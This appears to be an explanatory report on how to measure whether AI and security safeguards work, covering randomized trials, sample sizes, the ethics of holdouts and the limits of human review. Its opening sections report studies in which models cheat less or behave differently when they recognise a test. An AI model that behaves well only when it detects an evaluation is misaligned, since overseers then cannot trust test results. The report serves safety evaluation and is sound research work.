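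The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

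A test can even make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose worsened them.

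A tester can't mark every result down by a fixed amount to account for test awareness. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped the model's behavior, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

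Test awareness can also limit how much a clean result proves, however many prompts the test has. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risky model would recognise the whole test and behave well throughout. Its chance of a clean result is then at least 20%, even with five million prompts. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, so a clean result can't cut the odds that the model is risky by more than a factor of five. Kaur makes the more general point that a single strategy followed throughout a test limits the total information in its results. A tester can raise the limit only by making the test harder to recognise or by using evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

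### Harms that testing alone can't rule out

The table gives the number of clean trials needed if all four assumptions hold. In the middle columns, the comparison is again with a system half as risky.

| Failure rate | To halve the odds of the risky system | To cut them tenfold | To put the 95% upper bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
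| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.4 million | about 4.6 million | about 3 million |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for harms that occur once in a hundred requests, such as routine compliance with crude requests for abuse, but too few for most purposes when harms occur once in a thousand. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling, at which a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. The ceiling is a judgement. A developer with enough computing power could send several million prompts, but it is harder to write that many that are realistic and different from each other.

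Tests before release will therefore mostly miss rare actions by agents, like those Anthropic caught in its own use. A company is more likely to find them by monitoring a large volume of real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when one failure would be a catastrophe, as with help in making a biological weapon. Here, a clean run on a fixed list of prompts is very weak evidence, and so is a first year with no known failures. A developer would need evidence that skilled attackers failed using methods that work on an unprotected copy of the model, along with a safeguard that still works if the model gives a dangerous answer. Tests also miss misbehaviour that a model shows only when it detects no sign of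 a test, and adding prompts doesn't help, however often the model misbehaves outside tests.

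## Running randomized trials in live use

A company can learn how often a harm occurs by monitoring real use, but not how often it would occur without the mitigation. To estimate that, it can run a randomized trial, in which it randomly assigns users either to get the mitigation or to be in a control group that doesn't. With enough users, the two groups will be alike in nearly everything else that affects the harm, including things nobody thought to measure.

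Few such trials of AI safeguards exist. Computer security has better examples, in particular the trials of phishing training and an experiment with a security badge in Google's Chrome browser.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid another. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider.

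The provider randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of nearly 4,000. Everyone received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page. Its advice was either general or about the email they had clicked on, and it came either as text to read or as questions to answer. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

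On average, the failure rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The vacation email fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each training group.

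Without a control group, an employer could easily misread such figures. If it sent the vacation email in January, trained everyone who clicked, and sent the password email in June, the click rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if the training did nothing. In the opposite order, the training would seem to have made employees much more likely to click. Ho and colleagues note that some earlier studies reported falling click rates without a true control group, so less convincing emails could have caused the fall.

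The training had little chance to work because most people didn't read it. People ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. In an earlier laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on training. A laboratory study of people who pay attention may not show an employer how well training works for employees who want to get back to work.

The provider also required an annual security course. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it. This comparison wasn't randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

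In the groups that got questions to answer, people who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who hadn't. People weren't randomly assigned to finish a session, so the training may not have caused this difference. Those patient enough to answer every question may also be more careful with their email. A training company could still present the result as the benefit of doing the training properly.

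Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the questions did teach people something. If the whole difference arose because careful people were more likely to finish, those who completed the reading page should have done better too, and they didn't. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because completing the reading page only took a click on a button at the bottom and so may be a weaker sign of care. The safest comparison is between whole groups as they were randomly assigned, and in that comparison no kind of training was best across all ten emails. An employer could test whether finishing helps by taking the people who click on an email's link and requiring a random half of them to finish the training.

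### Finding out which ingredient works

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had already reported a 15-month trial with 14,733 employees of another large company. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a fake email. That half went on to click 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, so the training may even have done harm.

The same trial tested warning banners above the emails. A third of the employees saw no banner, a third saw a short one, and a third saw one that listed what was suspicious about the email. These groups clicked 3,964, 1,427 and 1,289 times respectively. Because the researchers assigned banners and training independently, they could test both on the same people, and they found that only the banners worked. The extra detail in the longer banner made no significant difference. Banners would help less in practice, because a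 filter must first flag the email as suspicious.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to separate the effects of the training's components. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees received three fake emails. Some who entered their password on the fake website saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no follow-up. The table covers people who fell for at least one email.

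| What people got after a failure | People | Entered a password twice | Entered a password all three times | Clicked all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% | 6.6% |

The training helped more than doing nothing, but it was no better than the warning email at keeping people from entering their passwords, and people who got the warning clicked on fewer links. Lain and colleagues concluded that the training works by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. They would probably have attributed the benefit to the content if they had compared the training only with doing nothing.

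The numbers are small, since the 7.9% is ten people and the 0.7% is one. The warning email also carried a threat and involved the manager, so we can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of worrying about the boss. Another group that got a plain reminder would have helped with this. An AI company testing a safety tutorial could likewise include a group that gets only a one-line notice at the same moment.

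### Chrome's experiment with hiding a security badge

A trial can also test a mitigation that everyone already has. For years, browsers showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had bought an extended-validation certificate, which is issued only after the seller checks the company's legal identity. This badge was supposed to help people notice fake sites, which wouldn't have it.

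In January 2019 Google hid the badge for a random 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of users. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) reasoned that people who relied on the badge would behave more cautiously when it was missing from a familiar site.

| On sites with the certificate | Badge shown | Badge hidden |
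|---|---|---|
| Visits, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Forms submitted per visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started per visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Site information panel opened per visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was too large to be chance. The badge was a large button that opened the panel, and people who opened the panel seldom did anything in it, so many of the extra clicks may have been accidental. Google moved the badge into the panel in Chrome 77, and Mozilla announced that it would remove the badge from Firefox.

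The trial imitated an attack with a perfect copy of a real site and didn't count actual frauds. Thompson and colleagues accept that the badge might help against other attacks, for example if its absence led someone to look at an odd web address. An average over all sites could also hide an effect on a few. On one of the 20 most popular sites with the certificate, people who weren't shown the badge made 14.3 visits on average and people who were shown it made 18.6, though the researchers couldn't adjust these averages for how much each person browsed. Google's Chrome Security UX team acknowledged that no single study was conclusive and also based its decision on earlier research.

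In *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator*, the certificate seller Sectigo objected that sites with the badge are rarely fraudulent. It cited research in which 0.4% of phishing sites with certificates had the extended kind, compared with 7% of harmless sites. It argued that people were therefore safer on sites with the badge and that browsers should make better use of the badge.

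The badge was good evidence that a site was honest. But these figures would be the same if nobody had ever looked at it, because criminals have little reason to pay for a certificate that takes days or weeks to get. The badge protects people only if its absence from a fake site changes what they do there. Its absence was also weak evidence of fraud, since 93% of harmless sites didn't have it either. By Sectigo's figures, a missing badge raises the odds that a site is fraudulent by only about 7% (0.996/0.93 ≈ 1.07). A missing badge would mean more to customers who remember that their bank's site normally has one, but the trial tested that situation and found almost no reaction.

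Sectigo also argued that browsers had kept changing the badge and that nobody had taught people what it meant. With a consistent design and some training, it said, people might come to miss the badge as they would miss a seat belt. That might be true of a redesigned badge, but it would need its own trial. Thompson and colleagues tested 14 variations of badges and web addresses in surveys, and none significantly changed how well people understood the identity or security of a login page.

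AI companies and their customers can easily make the same mistake. If businesses that buy a guardrail have fewer incidents than businesses that don't, the guardrail may work, or careful businesses may be more likely to buy one. Insurers' data on security controls have the same problem.

### Randomized tests of AI safeguards

Most randomized tests of AI warnings and labels are online experiments with recruited participants. They are better evidence than a survey of whether people like a warning, but they don't show what happens over months of ordinary use.

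*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) tested labels meant to protect people from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Legislators have proposed such labels. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also said that this could damage their relationships and well-being.

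The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A company that measured only trust in the chatbot would have concluded that the stronger labels worked.

An effect can be real even when the measured difference is not significant, so the researchers decided beforehand to count a result as evidence against a useful effect only if it ruled out, with 95% confidence, an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the strongest label, they could rule this out for willingness to make amends, where the largest plausible improvement was 0.09. They couldn't for people's belief that they were right, where it was 0.20, so the label may have had a small benefit there. The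 experiment covered only a single eight-turn conversation, and a banner that people see every day could have a larger or smaller effect.

Labels on AI-generated content have attracted more research, again mostly outside live products. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of British adults, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) describes the research on labels as mainly user studies with mixed results. In one experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label saying only that AI had made a post did little to change whether people intended to engage with it. Only a social media platform could easily measure how labels affect what people actually share, by showing labels to a random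 subset of its users.

Chatbot companies have also introduced break reminders and parental controls. There seem to be no published randomized tests of whether either reduces harm to users, although a company could easily test break reminders by turning them on for a randomly chosen group of users.

A trial can also involve an AI safeguard without testing it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 British pupils got help either from a human tutor or from an AI tutor, with a person checking each of the AI's messages before it was sent. The pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well. But no group used the AI tutor without the checks, so the trial can't show whether the checks made any difference.

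### Why a trial may need a group without AI

The most useful design so far comes from a school experiment. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of students. During practice sessions, one group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a chatbot designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. Nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

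When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than students who had never had the AI. The safeguards removed most of this loss. The trial could show both the harm and the reduction because it compared the ordinary chatbot with no AI and with the safer version. It didn't test the hints and the teachers' input separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

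If a model without safeguards causes no measurable harm, a trial can't show that a safeguard reduces harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

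Suppose a third group had used the same models with classifiers that blocked all help with the tasks. Its members would have been in the same position as the internet-only group, so about 6.6% should have finished. The unprotected group's rate was already slightly lower than that, so the classifiers would have shown no benefit. A company that skipped the internet-only group might have seen a low completion rate with the classifiers on and given the classifiers credit for it. Companion chatbots may present a similar problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of chatting with the companion app Replika with 21 days of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, so a safeguard against loneliness would have had little to improve in that group.

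This doesn't mean that the biology models were harmless. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is consistent with AI making novices 2.6 times as likely to finish, or much less likely. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4 times, though the data were also consistent with no improvement. AI models have also become far more capable since mid-2025.

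*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance how large an increase in dangerous ability would matter, then test whether the data rule out an increase that large, instead of treating "no significant difference" as a sign of safety. Ibrahim and colleagues set the same kind of standard for their labels.

### How many people a trial needs

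For a trial with two equal groups, the approximate number of people in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the share of people who come to harm without the mitigation and *p*₂ is the share with it. The part in square brackets measures how much chance blurs the result, and the part below the line is the square of the effect, so half the effect takes about four times as many people. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

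| Harm without the mitigation | Harm with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | 8.3% | about 4,500 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | about 47 million |

The effect at UC San Diego Health was the size of a fall from 10% to 8.3%. Ho and colleagues detected it with fewer than 4,500 people per group because everyone received several emails and four training groups shared one control group. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people per group, about four times as many as they had, to detect a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%.

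For rare harms, the size of each group can be worked out from the number of people in it expected to come to harm without the mitigation. That number must be about 47 to detect a halving and about 350 to detect a reduction of a fifth. The company in the earlier example that wanted to halve leaks of confidential documents would therefore need enough accounts in each group to expect leaks from about 47 of them without the filter.

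Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. That raises 7.84 to about 13, so every trial in the table would need about two-thirds more people. The company should randomize and count people rather than messages, because messages from one person tend to resemble each other.

The supplier of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could run all of these trials except perhaps the last. A hospital or school using the same chatbot could run only the first few, so it would have to pool its results with others' or rely on the supplier. Trials of this kind are impossible at any size for harms that would be catastrophic if they happened even once.

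### Holdouts, staggered rollouts and removal trials

In a holdout, a company launches a mitigation but withholds it from a small random share of users. It can keep the holdout for months to see whether the effect lasts. But a small holdout can only detect changes in rare harms if the product has many users. If a mitigation halves a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, a company with a 1% holdout would need about 32 million users to detect the change, and about 315,000 of them would not get the mitigation.

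In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the mitigation, but in random order. Each month, the company compares people who have it with people who are still waiting. This is easier to justify to users, and many software companies already release changes gradually. However, they often start with people who signed up for test versions, who differ from ordinary users. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the mitigation, which may be too soon for a rare or slow harm to show.

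A removal trial, like Chrome's, suits a mitigation that became standard before anyone tested it. The company only has to switch the mitigation off for a few people, and it can switch it back on at once if something goes wrong. However, people who rely on a safeguard may take time to change their habits, so a two-week trial can miss an effect that would appear after a year. They may also be worse off without the safeguard than people who never had it.

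None of these designs works well against attackers who can open new accounts at will. If 1% of accounts have no filter, an attacker can keep opening them until one is unfiltered. The attacker then causes the same harm as before, but all of it occurs in the holdout group, so the filter appears to have prevented harm in the other accounts. Adaptive testing is the better method for such attackers. Randomized trials are more useful for harms that ordinary users suffer by accident, such as bad medical advice, dependence on a companion chatbot or an agent deleting the wrong files.

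### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people and a mitigation would halve that rate. In a control group of 470,000, about 47 people will be harmed, and the mitigation would have protected about half of them. A company should work out these numbers before the trial starts. Most people would probably accept this to find out whether the mitigation works if the harm is an afternoon lost to bad advice. But a company shouldn't withhold a safeguard against suicide that it has good reason to think works.

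The argument for trials is that nobody knows beforehand which group will be better off. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month study, people who did not get the training clicked on fewer phishing links than those who did. A company that gives an untested safeguard to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without a control group it may never find out if the safeguard has hurt them. Thompson and colleagues made a similar point about Chrome, whose ordinary changes reach far more people than the 1% in their trial.

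None of the security trials asked for consent in advance, since people who expect a test behave differently. In the six-week phishing study, an ethics board waived consent because the risk was low. The company explained the study to everyone afterwards and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data, which 14 people did. In the 15-month study, the company never asked for consent or explained the study afterwards. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that fake emails would come but not when, and their employer assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. Google had no obligation to consult an outside ethics board, so it put its experiment through internal privacy and security reviews. It could have ended the experiment at any time.

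The six-week study is the best model for an AI company. But its participants were employees who already knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails, whereas a chatbot's users may include children and people in distress who don't know that a safeguard is missing. The company should get an outside review, exclude people at high risk, decide in advance what difference in harm will stop the trial, and tell users about the trial afterwards.

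If withholding a safeguard would be wrong, the company can still compare two versions of it, as the phishing researchers compared short and detailed banners. For example, half the users who mention suicide could see a helpline number, and the other half could see an offer to connect them directly. The trial would show which version works better, but not whether either is better than nothing.

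## Checking for harm and false reassurance

A trial that measures only the expected benefit can miss a mitigation that makes things worse. A well-known example comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people who have more frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports a manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by the spring of 1989. The US regulator had approved them for more serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that seemed harmless.

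The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the first large test of whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. According to the trial record kept by Veeva, 27 clinical centres began enrolling heart attack survivors in June 1987. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main trial. A random half then got the drug and the rest got a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. So the surrogate outcome had already improved in everyone in the main trial.

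After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference highly significant.

| Cause of death | On the drugs (755 patients) | On the placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
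| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

A doctor could hardly have noticed this in ordinary practice. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would typically have seen one or two deaths in ten months, which is not surprising after heart attacks. The patients' heart traces would also have improved. Milder side effects would not have alerted the doctor either, because they were equally common in both groups.

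According to some cardiologists, CAST's result also had limits that doctors later forgot. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the ban to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that many doctors switched to a different class of drugs with toxic effects of its own. Any claim that a mitigation harms or helps people should therefore specify which people.

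### Four ways a mitigation can do harm

**Direct injury.** A mitigation can cause more of the harm it is supposed to prevent, as the heart drugs did and as phishing training may have done in one of the trials described earlier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found an example among 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This step, which a manager might well add to get cleaner data, made people more likely to accept wrong figures, probably because accepting a figure was less work than correcting it.

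**Blocked legitimate use.** Over-refusal rates vary widely. In the tests described earlier, the WildGuard guardrail blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, while Anthropic's newest classifiers refused 0.05% of live traffic. At those rates, someone who makes ten requests a day would be blocked about once a day by the first and about once every 200 days by the second. The two filters look for different things, so these figures don't show which is better designed.

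Even refusing 0.05% of messages can be a serious burden if the refusals fall on a few people. Suppose one user in a thousand is a biologist, and biologists send as many messages as anyone else. If all the refusals went to them, half of their messages would be refused. Most refusals may also be mistakes. If one message in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one of the filter's 500 refusals per million messages can be correct. That may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but the company should know how many legitimate messages it refuses and who sends them.

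A mitigation can move risk elsewhere instead of removing it. A user whose request is blocked may try another route or another product. This may be easy, since the text-only guardrails that Zhang and colleagues tested did almost nothing against dangerous requests sent as images. But their experiment didn't measure how many people would switch to images. The harm can also move to different people. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) cites a case in which a sanction meant to protect children hurt other users of a chatbot, who were vulnerable to mental and relationship crises. Few measurements of displaced harm exist, partly because a company's logs don't show what people do after they leave.

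People may take less care when they think a safeguard is protecting them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, and those who favoured automation relied on it too much. A safety certificate that made reviewers trust a system more could therefore lead them to miss more errors. This evidence is indirect because nobody was randomly assigned to be sceptical. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels about flattering chatbots may give a "false sense of protection", but they didn't test whether people who saw a label dropped other precautions.

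### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots are designed to keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. After several suicides that families linked to chatbots, New York and California required makers of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to notify every user at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The rule took effect in November 2025. Companies that break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

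The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must say the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. An earlier version would have required the three-hourly reminders for all users, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

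A teenager who chats for two hours every evening may never see a reminder that appears every three hours. The laws also won't produce much evidence about whether reminders work. From July 2027, companies in California must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report the reminders' effects, and the number of referrals could rise or fall without any change in how many people come to harm.

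Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist that reminders can help even users who know they are talking to an AI, because they start to treat it like a human and a reminder interrupts the growing attachment (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 21-day trial of the companion app Replika, provides some support for this. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends, so a reminder might reduce that effect if it made the chatbot seem less human. But the researchers didn't randomly vary how human the chatbot seemed, and an effect on relationships can be good or bad.

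Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 against requiring reminders that a chatbot isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know the chatbot isn't human. Many confide in it because, not being human, it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken.

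Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could hurt people directly. Some users are comforted by a chatbot but saddened that it isn't a person, and an isolated user might feel even more alone after another reminder. In the most extreme case, they fear, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message. That message is evidence that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder would cause it. They don't reject all reminders, but call for research on when to send them and when to pause them.

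There is good evidence that users already know they are talking to an AI. Jaime Banks interviewed people who had lost their companions when the app Soulmate shut down. Banks told Scientific American that they understood the chatbot wasn't a real person but still felt deep grief. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults whom they had just been talking to, and 98–99% said an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen an AI label. Almost 30% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

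Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured the effect of an AI label. Their chatbot tried to persuade people to adopt a political position, and its instructions were to use facts and hide its aim. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
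|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The experiment ruled out the AI label changing the shift by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in that group remembered the label, so it didn't fail because people overlooked it. The instructions halved the effect by telling people something they didn't know. A reminder on a companion app might likewise do more if it explained, for example, that the company earns more when users stay longer, but nobody seems to have tested that.

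Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also found no detectable effect from a plain AI label. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that a label does little to make people think more critically about what a chatbot tells them. They are weak evidence about how a label affects attachment to a chatbot over months, because both used a single short conversation with people who weren't chosen for being lonely.

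The evidence that reminders do harm is weaker still. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. But when the researchers labelled all replies correctly, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. Regular users of a companion app already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder may not cause the same drop. There seems to be no published trial of three-hourly reminders among isolated users, so both the benefit legislators expect and the harm Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear remain unproven.

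A company can't run a trial in New York with a group that gets no reminders, but it can randomly vary the reminders' wording, or send them every hour to some users and every three hours to others. In California, it could withhold periodic reminders from some adults who know that the chatbot is an AI.

### Human review of automated decisions

Many policies require a person to check or approve automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 of them. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some say that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the evidence suggests they can't. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and by letting agencies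 and suppliers blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 AI agent systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

Whether review reduces errors depends on how many the reviewer introduces as well as how many the reviewer catches. Say that a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, that reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of those, and that they wrongly overturn a share *r* of the right ones. Then

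errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of its mistakes but overturn 3% of its correct decisions, the final error rate is 5.35%: 2.5% from mistakes they missed and 2.85% from correct decisions they overturned. Review has made the decisions slightly worse, although the log would contain 250 corrected mistakes per 10,000 cases. If a better model cuts the system's error rate to 1% and the reviewers catch and overturn decisions at the same rates, the final error rate is about 3.5%, more than three times what it would be without them. A company should therefore test its reviewers again whenever the model improves.

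Reviewers may miss errors because they approve everything when cases arrive too fast, lose attention when they only watch for exceptions, or adopt the machine's judgement as their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. Paying people bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

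*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a better design, an assistant for people who check debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. The assistant gave reviewers citations to help them establish whether the creditor's documents met each legal requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 88% to about 94%, and reviewers spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Citations probably help because checking a passage is easier than judging whether to trust the assistant's conclusion.

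This result is a reason not to conclude from Green's review that people can never do the job. But it only shows how much the assistant helped the reviewers. Whether a policy of requiring human review works depends on how much reviewers improve the machine's decisions, and measuring that requires a comparison group of cases that the machine decides alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving reviewers accurate expectations of the system and getting them to think slowly and deliberately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of review to the stakes. A person would approve each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, staff would monitor the rest for exceptions, and managers would review overall results. This saves attention for the cases that need it most, but monitoring works only if alerts can distinguish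 bad actions from merely unusual ones.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, show evidence that its staff can do the oversight it proposes, and get public approval. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. A simple test is to mix cases with known errors and cases known to be correct into the reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct cases they overturn. The planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who find one every few minutes will be more alert than usual.

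### When reassurance is worth having

In a 2007 essay, Bruce Schneier defended security theater with the example of the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. He put a baby's chance of being abducted at about 1 in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very little. But parents feared abduction far more than that risk warranted, and the bracelets made them feel about as safe as they already were.

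The argument could apply to some uses of AI. Suppose a hospital uses a program to write appointment letters and has found that it makes fewer mistakes than the typists did. Some patients distrust the letters and miss their appointments. If staff glance at each letter and the letter mentions this, more patients might come, even if the staff hardly ever find a mistake. The argument could apply here because the hospital measured the danger before reassuring anyone, patients' distrust was causing harm, and the statement to patients is true. The hospital could also try telling patients the error rate, which might work as well and cost less.

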